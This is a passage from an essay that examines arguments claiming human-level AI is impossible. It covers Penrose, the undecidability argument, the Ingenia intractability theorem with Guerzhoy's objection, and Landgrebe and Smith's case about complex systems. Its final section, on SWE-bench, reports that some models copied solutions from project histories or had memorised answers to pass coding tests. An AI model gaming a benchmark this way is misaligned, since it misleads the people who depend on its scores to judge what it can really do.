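A positive result would have supported only part of Penrose's argument. He needs gravity to cause collapse, but he also needs the results to be uncomputable in a useful way, not merely random, and he needs brains to use them in doing mathematics. In Diósi's model the collapses are random, which wouldn't help anyone see that a system is consistent. Superpositions are also hard to maintain in the warm, wet interior of a cell. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in microtubules would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and others disputed his assumptions and calculated a much longer time, though still less than a thousandth of a second.

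In his reply to Penrose, Aaronson mostly urges caution. He would wait for evidence before giving up either standard quantum mechanics or the accounts of the brain that neuroscientists overwhelmingly favour. He sees no sign that brains can solve even NP-hard problems quickly, let alone uncomputable ones. He also doubts that uncomputable processes in the brain would explain consciousness, because a device that solved the halting problem would seem just as robotic as any other computer.

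At the meeting where Aaronson gave this reply, Penrose surprised him by offering to argue without Gödel's theorem. Penrose argued that natural selection could never have produced an algorithm for finding mathematical truths, because it would not have helped anyone escape a sabre-toothed tiger. He concluded that evolution must have given people a general capacity for understanding, which he believes is not algorithmic. Aaronson answered that biologists' claims that something could not have evolved have often been wrong. The argument also assumes the point in dispute, since a general capacity for understanding might itself be algorithmic.

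Even if Penrose is right about everything, engineers might still build a machine that uses the same kind of collapse.

### Undecidability and the simulation of the universe

In 2025 the physicists Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss, Arshid Shabir and Francesco Marino published a more ambitious argument of this type in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. They treat a final theory of physics as a formal system, with axioms from which a computation would generate space, time and everything in them. Gödel's theorem and related results imply that such a system can't prove every truth it can express. They conclude that no purely algorithmic theory can be complete, and that some facts about reality are accessible only through "non-algorithmic understanding". They argue that the universe therefore can't be a simulation, since any simulation is algorithmic.

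If they were right, the existence argument would lose its premise about universal computers. But their conclusion does not follow, because a simulation has to compute what happens next, and it can do that without being able to prove every truth about what it simulates.

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, is a good counterexample. It takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead, and a cell's next state depends only on its present state and how many of its eight neighbours are alive. No program can determine, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will eventually die out, but a home computer can simulate the game perfectly, step by step.

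Physics contains undecidable questions too. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no program can determine, for every material of a certain idealised kind, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. But their theorem concerns infinitely large pieces of material. Given enough time, a computer could calculate the energies of any finite piece in their model to any desired accuracy. To undermine the existence argument, Faizal and his colleagues would need a finite physical process whose next step no computer can calculate, and Gödel's theorem does not show that one exists.

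### Ideal mathematicians and real ones

Even if someone repaired Penrose's argument and proved that no machine can match the mathematical output of the human mind, the proof would be about an idealised mind. Koellner says he is not considering actual people, with their limitations and defects. The mind in his system knows every truth of elementary logic, including some that take more symbols to write down than there are particles in the observable universe. Penrose's argument is also about an idealised mathematician.

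Real mathematicians make mistakes and have limited time and energy. Together they have proved only a finite number of theorems, which a program could store. A more useful program could search for proofs. Nearly all published results in mathematics follow in principle from the standard axioms of set theory, and a program that worked through every possible derivation from those axioms would eventually reach each of those results. The search would take far too long, but for reasons unrelated to Gödel's theorem.

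Most mathematicians also believe that the standard axioms are consistent, although the axioms can't prove this if it is true. A programmer can add this belief as an axiom. To stay ahead of the machine, people would have to keep recognising new Gödel sentences as the additions continued, past the first infinite series and through further ones. Chalmers suggests that any advantage people have over machines would have to appear at the outer limits of this process, where the next step may be too complex for people as well. Very little mathematical work involves reasoning at those limits, and no other job requires it.

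Aaronson predicts that, within years, AI built with current methods will match the best human performance in any contest that has objective rules, wasn't designed specifically to tell people from machines, and provides enough examples for an AI to study. Penrose's views seem to conflict with this, but Aaronson can't think of a contest that would settle the matter. The task Penrose has in mind is to *see* that the axioms of set theory are consistent, and a machine can always claim to have seen it. The judges could ask for a proof instead, but machines can produce proofs, and by 2026 AI systems were proving new results.

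## The argument that learning human behaviour is intractable

Lucas and Penrose argued that no program could do everything a human mind does. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that such a program exists, and even that it would run fast, but argue that engineers have no realistic way to find it. They claim to "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They call this result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr Ingenia, a fictional engineer who tries to build such a system with machine learning.

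They conclude that anything engineers build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that today's systems are "decoys". If they are right, engineers could fail to build strong AI by 2200 because the search takes too long.

### The AI-by-Learning problem

Ingenia works from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b* that a person might show in it, such as a question and an answer. A distribution *D* determines how often each pair occurs, and Ingenia can sample from *D* repeatedly.

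To state the problem exactly, van Rooij and colleagues write each situation as a string of *n* zeros and ones and each behaviour as a string of some other fixed length. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of those that a person might show in situation *s*. Given a number *K* and a way of sampling from *D*, the task is to find a program, at most *K* bits long, for an algorithm *A* that satisfies this condition:

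Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that *A* responds as a person might to a situation drawn at random from *D*. The fraction |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the success rate of blind guessing, which van Rooij and colleagues assume is the same in every situation. If there are 1,024 possible behaviours and 4 of them are humanlike, guessing succeeds about 0.4% of the time. The last term, ε(*n*), is the margin by which *A* must beat guessing.

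Ingenia may also be unlucky with her samples, so the search only has to succeed with some probability δ(*n*). Both δ(*n*) and ε(*n*) must be *non-negligible*, meaning they may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If ε(*n*) is 1/*n* and situations are 1,000 bits long, *A* has to be right about 0.5% of the time instead of 0.4%.

The other conditions also make Ingenia's task easier. The data contain no errors, she can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and she knows that a suitable program exists. Real engineers have none of these advantages, so van Rooij and colleagues regard the engineers' problem as at least as hard as hers.

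### The reduction

The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues call "somewhat unnatural" and which has no special connection to human cognition. Each example now pairs a string *x* of *n* bits with a single bit *y*, and we know in advance that one of two things is true:

1. Some fast program of at most *k* bits always gives the right *y*.
2. No program of at most *k* bits, however slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−δ)).

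Here δ is a constant between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to δ(*n*). If *n* is 1,000 and δ is 0.1, the extra term is about 10⁻¹⁵¹, so in the second case short programs do no better than a coin toss. The problem is to determine which case holds.

Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning fast. We could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the behaviour, and set *K* equal to *k*. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so guessing succeeds half the time.
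2. Run M on a set of examples to get a program.
3. Test the program on new examples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best score.
5. If the best score is clearly above one half, answer that the first case holds. Otherwise, answer that the second does.

If a perfect short program exists, M will sometimes find a short program that beats guessing. Even if M succeeds in only one run in a hundred, 500 runs will include a success more than 99% of the time, and a million test examples are enough to distinguish a program that is right 51% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time. In the second case, there is no good short program for M to find. So a fast solution to AI-by-Learning would give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, and if Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, AI-by-Learning must be too.

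### Why Perfect-vs-Chance is hard

The hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance comes from a theorem in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara (2022). Hirahara starts with a puzzle that researchers already knew to be NP-hard. It is like finding the smallest set of keys that opens a vault with many locks, given a rule about which keys open it, such as "keys 1 and 2, or key 3 together with either key 4 or key 5". For long rules, even a rough answer is NP-hard to find.

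Hirahara turns each vault into a learning problem. Every key becomes a long random string of bits. To make an example, he picks a secret bit *y* at random and splits it into shares, so that recovering it takes a set of keys that opens the vault. He then hides the shares in *x*, so that only a program containing the matching key can read a share. A program that stores enough keys to open the vault always gets *y* right, and a program too short to store them can only guess.

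If each key is a million bits long and ten keys open the vault, a program of about ten million bits will work. If the vault needs 100 keys, a program that short is useless. Anyone who could use the examples to tell which case holds would therefore learn roughly how many keys the vault needs, and estimating that number is the NP-hard puzzle.

Like other intractability results, this one depends on the conjecture that NP-hard problems have no fast method, which here must also rule out methods that use random choices. The limit on the program's length matters more than this assumption.

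Hirahara remarks that it is easy to find a program that fits his examples if the program can be longer. The secret bit always depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits of *x* is odd or even. Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, identifies those bits, and storing the resulting rule takes only about as many bits as *x*. It is hard to determine whether a much shorter program would also fit the examples.

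Van Rooij and colleagues mention that Ingenia could buy more memory, but they treat this as the same problem with a larger *K*. In Hirahara's examples, enough memory makes the learning problem easy. Companies that build AI don't need the shortest program that behaves like a person, only one they can afford to run.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Even with the limit on length, the theorem doesn't establish what van Rooij and colleagues claim. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that *D* is the distribution of human behaviour when they introduce Ingenia's problem, but in the proof it can be any distribution whose examples a fast program can generate.

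The reduction needs the second meaning, because it runs M on examples about vaults and keys. A method that learns human behaviour might be useless on such examples, and the reduction would then fail. The paper's appendix avoids this by requiring M to work "regardless of the distribution". The proof is then valid, but it shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program can produce. Guerzhoy notes that researchers have known this, at least in outline, since the computer scientist Leslie Valiant founded the modern theory of learning in 1984.

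Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, and people rarely utter strings of random words. Guerzhoy compares the mistake of treating behaviour as arbitrary to a mistake about SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false for each variable makes a logical formula true. SAT is NP-complete, but it is easy for formulas whose clauses each contain only two variables. Someone who wants to show that a particular formula is hard therefore has to examine that formula and can't rely on the hardness of SAT in general.

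He also gives a *reductio ad absurdum* based on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with what they show. If we replace "human-like behaviour" with "the correct label for a photograph" throughout the proof, every step still works. The proof would then show that no machine can learn to label ImageNet photographs in a realistic time, but a neural network learned to do this well in 2012.

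Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that ImageNet is a narrow task, whereas human abilities extend to an unlimited range of situations, but their proof doesn't use that difference. Guerzhoy's other example avoids the issue because it has no natural limit on size. A machine has to learn to tell whether the average brightness of a picture is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is easy for pictures of any size, but the proof would apply to it too.

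The same confusion undermines the claim about a lower bound. Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's task easier by giving her perfect data, but they made it harder by asking her to learn patterns that no human ever produces. They haven't shown that the resulting task is easier overall than the real one.

This objection seems to defeat the proof. It doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy says he hasn't proved the opposite of the original claim. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable.

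Van Rooij and Guest have since repeated the claim to psychologists, adding that the Sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI. They don't appear to have published an answer to Guerzhoy. In a Radboud University news item, they make the separate point that people compiled tide tables long before anyone could explain the tides. That is a good reason not to mistake an AI system for a theory of the mind, but a machine can match human performance without being one.

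### What the theorem would say about existing machines

The theorem's target is so low that its conclusion is hard to believe about real people. Suppose the behaviours are replies of 20 characters from an alphabet of 50. There are about 10³⁴ possible replies, nearly all of them gibberish. Blind guessing would almost never produce a sensible one, so a program that replied sensibly once in a hundred attempts would easily pass the test.

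Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless say that existing systems fail to meet even this standard. No test on situations of a fixed length can strictly contradict them, because the theorem is about what happens as situations grow longer without limit. But for the same reason, the theorem doesn't establish the length at which a machine must start to fail, or whether anyone ever meets a situation that long.

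They also write that AI systems will always be wrong in "exponentially many situations". But a system can be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be right in most of them. If each situation is described by 1,000 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible situations, and a program that made mistakes in 1% of them would be wrong in about 2⁹⁹³.

When a system looks humanlike, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that nobody has tested it hard enough. They cite cases in which stricter tests exposed differences between people and machines, and such tests are valuable. However, only a sound theorem could justify deciding in advance that every apparent success is an illusion.

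They make a similar argument against building a mind in parts. If engineers could tractably build models of vision, language and reasoning, and tractably combine them, they could tractably build the whole, which the theorem rules out. This argument is valid, but it is no stronger than the theorem.

### Three obstacles to a repair

Guerzhoy thinks that someone could try to prove the theorem for genuine human behaviour, and he describes three obstacles.

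The first is to define human behaviour mathematically. A reduction to a learning problem has to specify exactly which examples count as human, and nobody has such a definition. One possible reply is that human behaviour is so varied that it is "almost" arbitrary. Van Rooij and colleagues don't prove this, though Guerzhoy would find such a proof very interesting.

Someone could instead look for a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can encrypt messages by following rules with pencil and paper, and some encrypted messages look random to anyone without the key. If a spy adds secret random digits to each message and never reuses them, no machine can learn to predict the result. People without the digits can't predict it either, so the example doesn't show a human ability that machines lack. Guerzhoy's second obstacle is that the hard part has to be interesting in its own right.

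The difficulty of learning also depends on what the data contains. If the examples include the intermediate steps that people write down, the rule may become much easier to learn. People may also follow only rules that are already known, or rules close to them. If the training data contained a program for each of these rules, a machine might not have to discover them from inputs and outputs.

The third obstacle is inductive bias. Despite the no free lunch theorems, a learning method can have a bias that suits one kind of problem very well. The network that learned ImageNet in 2012, for example, looked for the same small patterns in every part of a photograph, so it didn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. A proof would have to show that no such bias, known or unknown, could make human behaviour learnable.

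Van Rooij seems to have described the theorem more cautiously at least once. According to a report on a talk, published in Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch journal of language and literature, she and her colleagues presented the theorem as showing that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Machine learning depends on choosing such assumptions well.

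### Older proofs that learning is hard

Researchers had proved that learning is hard in the worst case decades before the Ingenia theorem. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a neural network with only three nodes, two of which receive the inputs and pass their results to the third. Each node computes a weighted sum of its inputs and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold. They proved that it is NP-complete to determine whether any weights and thresholds make this network agree with a given list of examples.

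Larger networks can be easier to train, so this does not necessarily rule out training networks with billions of connections. Blum and Rivest themselves described a case in which a training problem is hard for one network but easy for a more powerful one.

A result by Leonard Pitt and Valiant from the same year, which Hirahara cites, illustrates how this can happen. Suppose a bank approves a loan if an applicant meets every condition on at least one of three lists. Finding three lists that fit the bank's past decisions is NP-hard. But any such rule can also be written as many small checks, each of which passes if at least one of up to three conditions holds. With 100 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are about 1.3 million possible checks. A program can start with all of them, cross out every check that a successful applicant failed, and use the rest as its rule. This is fast, and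 with enough examples the rule is reliable, though it is far longer than three lists.

In 1989 Michael Kearns and Valiant found a kind of hardness that longer programs can't avoid. They used encrypted messages as examples. In a public-key code, anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of the private key can decrypt it, so a codebreaker can produce any number of encrypted messages paired with the originals. If a learning program could use these examples to predict even one bit of new messages noticeably better than chance, it would weaken the code. A small neural network that contains the key can decrypt the messages. So if the code is secure, some things that a small network can do are infeasible to learn from examples.

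*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) explains that intractability results of this type hold no matter how many examples the learner has. In other learning problems, a fast method fails when examples are scarce but succeeds when there are more, so a task that is hard to learn from little data may not stay hard.

None of these theorems has turned out to be wrong. Nobody trains neural networks to break modern codes from examples, because nobody expects it to work. Neural networks could still succeed elsewhere, because engineers weren't trying to do what the theorems rule out. They used networks much larger than the smallest that would fit the data, accepted some errors, and worked on photographs, speech and text, which have a lot of structure.

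In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that separated fitting the training data from generalising to new data. They replaced the labels on 50,000 small photographs with random ones and trained large networks on them. The networks learned the random labels perfectly, despite the worst-case results about training, but did no better than guessing on new photographs because there was no pattern to learn. Similar networks trained on the true labels also did well on new photographs. Whether a network learns anything useful therefore depends heavily on the data, which the worst-case theorems leave unspecified.

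### Worst cases and the problems people actually meet

Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives a more general reply. It mainly addresses a different argument, which the technologist Ramez Naam made against sudden leaps in machine intelligence. Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. A machine twice as capable as its designers could then design a successor only about 1.4 times as capable as those designers, or 70% as capable as itself. Gwern's reply also applies to claims that complexity theory rules out human-level AI.

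The salesperson problem can be far easier in practice than in the worst case. Gwern notes that researchers have found the shortest tour of 85,900 points. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 towns and cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Eliminating the last fraction of a per cent can take an enormous amount of computation, for a difference that would matter to few travellers.

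People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that is bad at recognising its surroundings can follow barcodes on the floor. Complexity theory normally ignores constant factors, so running time can grow at the same rate on two machines even if one is a million times faster.

Gwern quotes a remark by Aaronson that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit human brains as much as computers. To outdo people, machines would only need imperfect methods that work better than people's, not fast solutions to every case of an NP-hard problem.

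Mathematics has the same gap between theory and practice. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) discusses the argument that finding proofs is inherently difficult because the general problem is computationally complex. It points out that the argument treats proof discovery as a problem with infinitely many cases. Mathematicians work on a small selection of these, chosen partly because they hope to solve them.

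It would be a mistake to dismiss complexity theory altogether, since banks rely on the difficulty of breaking codes. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* comes close to doing so when it claims that the theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or people. A comment on the forum version of Gwern's essay, *Complexity no bar to AI*, more sensibly calls complexity a decent rule of thumb. Sorting a list is easy in theory and in practice, and simulating quantum systems on ordinary computers tends to be hard in both. The same comment adds that if complexity forbade general intelligence, people wouldn't have it.

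That last point doesn't directly refute van Rooij and colleagues, because they accept that human cognition is computable and may be fast. They argue that it is hard to find a program that does what human cognition does from examples of human behaviour.

### What a sound result would still need

A sound proof would have to connect a hard problem to things people really do. The most direct way would be to find an ordinary human ability and show how to translate every instance of the hard problem into examples of that ability. If children acquire the ability from similar examples in a few years, the proof would also have to show why engineers couldn't give a machine the bias that children inherit.

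The proof would also have to cover programs of any practical size, not just the shortest ones. Hirahara explains that the usual forms of reduction can't prove this kind of learning NP-hard unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (Kabanets, Goldberg and Juvekar, 2026) reports a conditional NP-hardness result of this type, which assumes that a powerful form of encryption for programs is possible and that an unproved conjecture about the lengths of logical proofs is true. But the result concerns what a learner must do in the worst case, and human behaviour may be nothing like the worst case.

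To bridge that gap, a proof would need a result about typical difficulty. Nobody has ruled out a world, which complexity theorists call *Heuristica*, where NP-hard problems have some very hard cases but are easy on average. Hirahara reports that in such a world, learning would be feasible from any examples that small circuits can generate. So nobody has shown that P ≠ NP implies learning is hard for an engineer with enough memory. Most experts believe that secure codes exist, and therefore that we don't live in Heuristica, but this is an assumption beyond P ≠ NP.

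Hirahara and Nanashima's *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* shows that NP is hard on average exactly when it is hard on average to estimate the length of the shortest program that fits noisy data reasonably well. This is much closer to the kind of theorem that van Rooij and colleagues need. But "on average" here refers to mathematically defined collections of learning problems, and nobody has shown that learning to behave like a person is a typical member of any of them.

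The theorem also gives no bounds for situations of realistic size. Van Rooij and colleagues say that situations of realistic complexity would require astronomical resources, but they don't say how long such a situation would be or how many steps one of that length would require.

Finally, the theorem would cover only machines that learn from records of what people do. Ingenia may use any method she likes, but she learns about people only by sampling their behaviour. Engineers can also study brains, write rules by hand, or let a program practise on problems whose answers it can check. In 2017, AlphaZero learned chess by playing only against itself, and soon played better than any person. Its style was often unlike a human player's, so it might have scored poorly as an imitation of human chess. Human-level AI has to match what people can achieve, which doesn't always require behaving as they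 do.

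## The argument that complex systems cannot be modelled

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith defend a broader claim than the Ingenia theorem. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), they argue that no method can produce an adequate model of human intelligence, so no machine will ever match it. They call this a mathematical impossibility.

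Landgrebe and Smith restated their case in October 2026, roughly as follows:

1. Computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. So no program can reproduce the behaviour that comes from human intelligence.

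Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody can ever know the brain's dynamics well enough to model them, so faster computers wouldn't help. Unlike Penrose, they don't claim that the dynamics would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. They are strict materialists, and their argument doesn't involve a soul.

### Logic systems and complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith use *logic system* for anything whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. USI's *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a Swiss university's report on a seminar about the book, gives the motion of planets and a combustion engine as examples. The global climate, the stock market and living organisms are *complex systems*. The book lists seven features of such systems, which Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, summarises:

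- Their parts, and even the kinds of parts, come and go.
- Different kinds of parts interact in different ways and can change roles.
- Several of the basic physical forces act at once.
- They are non-ergodic, so averages over their possible states don't predict the course they take.
- A supply of energy keeps them from settling down.
- The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
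- They are chaotic, so small differences at the start can become large ones.

Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, quotes the book's definitions of the model a builder would need. A model is *synoptic* if someone can use it to build or emulate a system or one of its components, and *adequate* if any errors are too small to matter for its purpose. A weather model may be adequate for deciding whether to carry an umbrella tomorrow, but not for choosing a dry hour next month. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, call a forecast a partial emulation of the weather, and hold that computers can at best emulate the mind in the same way.

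### A gamble with two averages

A process is *ergodic* if its average over time in one history equals its average over all possible histories. Rolling a die is ergodic, because one die rolled a million times gives an average close to 3.5, and so do a million dice rolled once. Suppose instead that someone picks at random between a coin with two heads and a coin with two tails, then tosses it forever. Over all possible histories, half the tosses are heads, but any one history contains only heads or only tails. This process is non-ergodic, yet after one toss anyone can predict every later toss.

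Landgrebe and Smith use a less obvious example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. The expected factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But in the long run a player wins about half the rounds, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The factor per round is therefore √0.9, or about 0.949, which is a loss of about 5%.

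If many players start with $100 each, their average wealth after 100 rounds should be about $13,150, but the median player has 52 cents and about 86% of players have lost money. The average is high because a few players have enormous fortunes.

A player who trusted the expected factor would be ruined, but a short calculation gives a better policy. If the player stakes a fraction *f* of their wealth each round, a win multiplies total wealth by 1 + 0.5*f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − 0.4*f*. A win and a loss together multiply it by 1 + 0.1*f* − 0.2*f*², which is largest when *f* is 1/4. With a quarter staked each round, the factors are 1.125 and 0.9, and wealth grows by about 0.6% a round in the long run. The median player then has about $186 after 100 rounds.

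So non-ergodicity alone doesn't stop a simple program from doing well. Landgrebe and Smith caution that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. That is fair, since the odds and payoffs in the gamble never change. But the argument then depends on the world lacking stable patterns, and a non-ergodic process can still have very stable patterns, as the two coins do.

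### Learning when conditions change

A learning program adjusts itself to fit its training examples. The standard theory guarantees that it will also do well on new examples if they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep producing situations that no training distribution covers, so good results in training don't guarantee good results later.

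The lack of a guarantee doesn't imply failure, though. A doctor trained in Oslo has no mathematical guarantee of diagnosing patients correctly in Nairobi. Some diseases will be unfamiliar, but hearts and lungs work the same way in both cities. To prove that machines must fail, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that the features that change are always the ones that matter for the task.

Some guarantees also hold when conditions change. In 1989 the computer scientists Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth analysed a program that makes yes-or-no predictions by consulting a panel of advisers. It gives every adviser the same weight at first, follows the weighted majority, and halves the weight of each adviser who turns out to be wrong. If there are 16 advisers and the best of them makes 10 mistakes, the program makes at most 33, even if an opponent chooses the events to mislead it. The guarantee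 does not assume that events come from a fixed distribution, but it is only relative to the best adviser, so the program may be useless if all the advisers are bad.

Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing on the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. They point out that the theorems don't show that training will ever find the right network, or that intelligent behaviour is a fixed function.

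### Their replies to the simulation argument

If a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system, it can simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith give three replies to this argument.

They correctly object that the premise is a conjecture, and add that physics models nature only very incompletely outside artificial or idealised settings. But gaps in physicists' knowledge are not evidence that nature does anything uncomputable.

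They also object that nobody could obtain the equations and starting state for all the particles in a brain. This objection matters mainly if a simulation has to track every particle.

Their remaining objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one course of a non-ergodic system, and would not be a predictive model of an open environment. A person also lives only one life and has no predictive model of the whole environment, yet performs at human level. A simulated brain with cameras, microphones and a way to act would be in the same position.

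Landgrebe and Smith accept that a simulation could be possible in principle, because their thesis is that nobody can obtain the necessary model in practice. If they are right, the obstacle is a limit on what people can find out, so calling it a mathematical impossibility is misleading.

### Whether a builder needs a model of the whole system

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes Landgrebe and Smith's claim that the "only way" to engineer human-level intelligence is to create a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system. But evolution produced brains without a model of anything. Landgrebe and Smith answer that evolution was itself a complex process, which no computer can reproduce. Even so, evolution shows that a process can produce intelligence without a model of it.

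Engineers often build things they can't fully model, such as trained neural networks. Rapaport notes that the book's own examples of systems beyond exact mathematical analysis include steam engines and computers, both of which people have built.

The book also offers a short deductive argument, which Simon examines in his 2024 paper. Any algorithm is a combination of simple functions, and the computer that runs it is a logic system. According to Landgrebe and Smith, the algorithm can therefore model only a logic system, even when people use it to approximate a complex system. Simon replies that this confuses the machine running a model with the thing the model represents.

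An accident in 1961 supports Simon's view. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout, typing 0.506 where the machine had stored 0.506127. The new run soon drifted from the old one, and after a couple of simulated months the two no longer resembled each other. The computer had followed fixed rules throughout, yet the weather it simulated was chaotic. Simon adds in the review that the training of neural networks has several of the seven features. For example, it is non-ergodic, because where training ends up can depend on where it started.

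He also distinguishes between predicting a particular hurricane and simulating a realistic one. Forecasters can't predict to the minute when a storm now at sea will reach land, but they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, nobody may ever be able to build a program that makes every choice a particular person would make, but a human-level machine doesn't have to be a copy of anyone.

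### Why brains cope

Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. If the brain does this by using adequate models of its surroundings, then such models are possible. If it does this without them, a machine might be able to as well.

Complexity alone doesn't explain how brains cope, because a hurricane is also a complex system and it can't solve problems. To argue that brains cope because they are complex systems, Landgrebe and Smith would have to explain how complexity helps a brain choose a good action, and why no program could get the same help.

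Simon doubts that people cope with complex systems as well as the argument requires. Someone who doesn't know what the weather will be packs both an umbrella and suntan lotion, and most investors fail to beat the market. People rely on rules of thumb, many of which a computer could easily follow. He suggests that the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. Landgrebe and Smith deny that their book argues from people's ability to cope in the way Simon describes, and they put more weight on the complexity of the brain.

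They also claim that mathematics can describe only regularities. But brains depend on regularities too. A traveller can open an unfamiliar kind of door because it resembles other doors, and because hands, hinges and gravity work as they did before. If a situation had nothing in common with anything in a person's past or in the evolution of the species, the person could respond well only by luck.

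### Impossible, or impossible with present mathematics

Rapaport objects that "complex systems cannot be modelled" could mean either that no known mathematics can model them or that no possible mathematics could. Landgrebe and Smith need the second reading, and they say they mean impossibility for purely mathematical reasons, like that of solving the halting problem. But Rapaport finds that their evidence supports only the first. In places they write only that "existing" mathematics or "known" types of model fall short.

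Landgrebe and Smith examine the available methods one by one and explain what each can't do, rather than giving a proof that covers every possible method. Their book grants that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but says that leaders in the field have ruled out the revolution that would be needed. Rapaport reports that it cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, whose opinions deserve attention but aren't a proof.

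Rapaport also notices that the book comes close to defining complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough for reliable use in technology. That definition makes it trivially true that nobody can adequately model a complex system, but leaves open whether human thinking is one. If complex systems are instead those with the seven features, the brain probably qualifies. Landgrebe and Smith would then have to prove that the seven features rule out an adequate model, which they haven't done.

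Part of Rapaport's criticism seems unfair. He says that by "adequate" Landgrebe and Smith mean "perfect", but they deny this, and the definition in their book allows harmless errors. They do sometimes require much more than human performance, however. For self-driving cars, they demand "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof", which human drivers don't have. Rapaport's standard, that the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do, is more sensible.

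He also doubts that a model of thinking has to include everything in the brain. A balloonist needs to know the temperature and pressure of the gas, but a list of its atoms' positions would only be a distraction. Whether thinking can be described at a similarly convenient level is unknown, and the complexity of brain tissue doesn't settle the question.

### What the coding tests show

Rising benchmark scores look like evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's argument, so they devote much of their 2026 paper to flaws in the benchmarks. One of their main examples is SWE-bench, a set of real problem reports from open-source software projects. An AI program has to fix the code, and the project's own tests determine whether it has succeeded.

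In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop using SWE-bench Verified, a popular version of the test, because many tasks were faulty and some models had evidently seen the answers in training. It recommended a harder version, SWE-bench Pro. Landgrebe and Smith report that leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro at its release in 2025, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They acknowledge that harder tasks explain some of the gap.

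Their figure was out of date by October 2026. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* put the top score at 80.3%, up from 23.3%. But OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post, describes a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as written. Some required the program to guess the exact names the original programmers had used.

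If no program could legitimately pass a broken task, the highest legitimate score would be about 70% by OpenAI's estimate, and a score of 80.3% would mean that some answers came from memory, copying or lucky guesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

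Copying probably doesn't explain most of the rise. When researchers at the coding company Cursor blocked access to those records and restricted internet access, one model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog. The report is second-hand, and the model might still have remembered some answers from training. But 73.0% is more than three times the best score at the test's release, so the low scores of 2025 didn't reflect a lasting limit.

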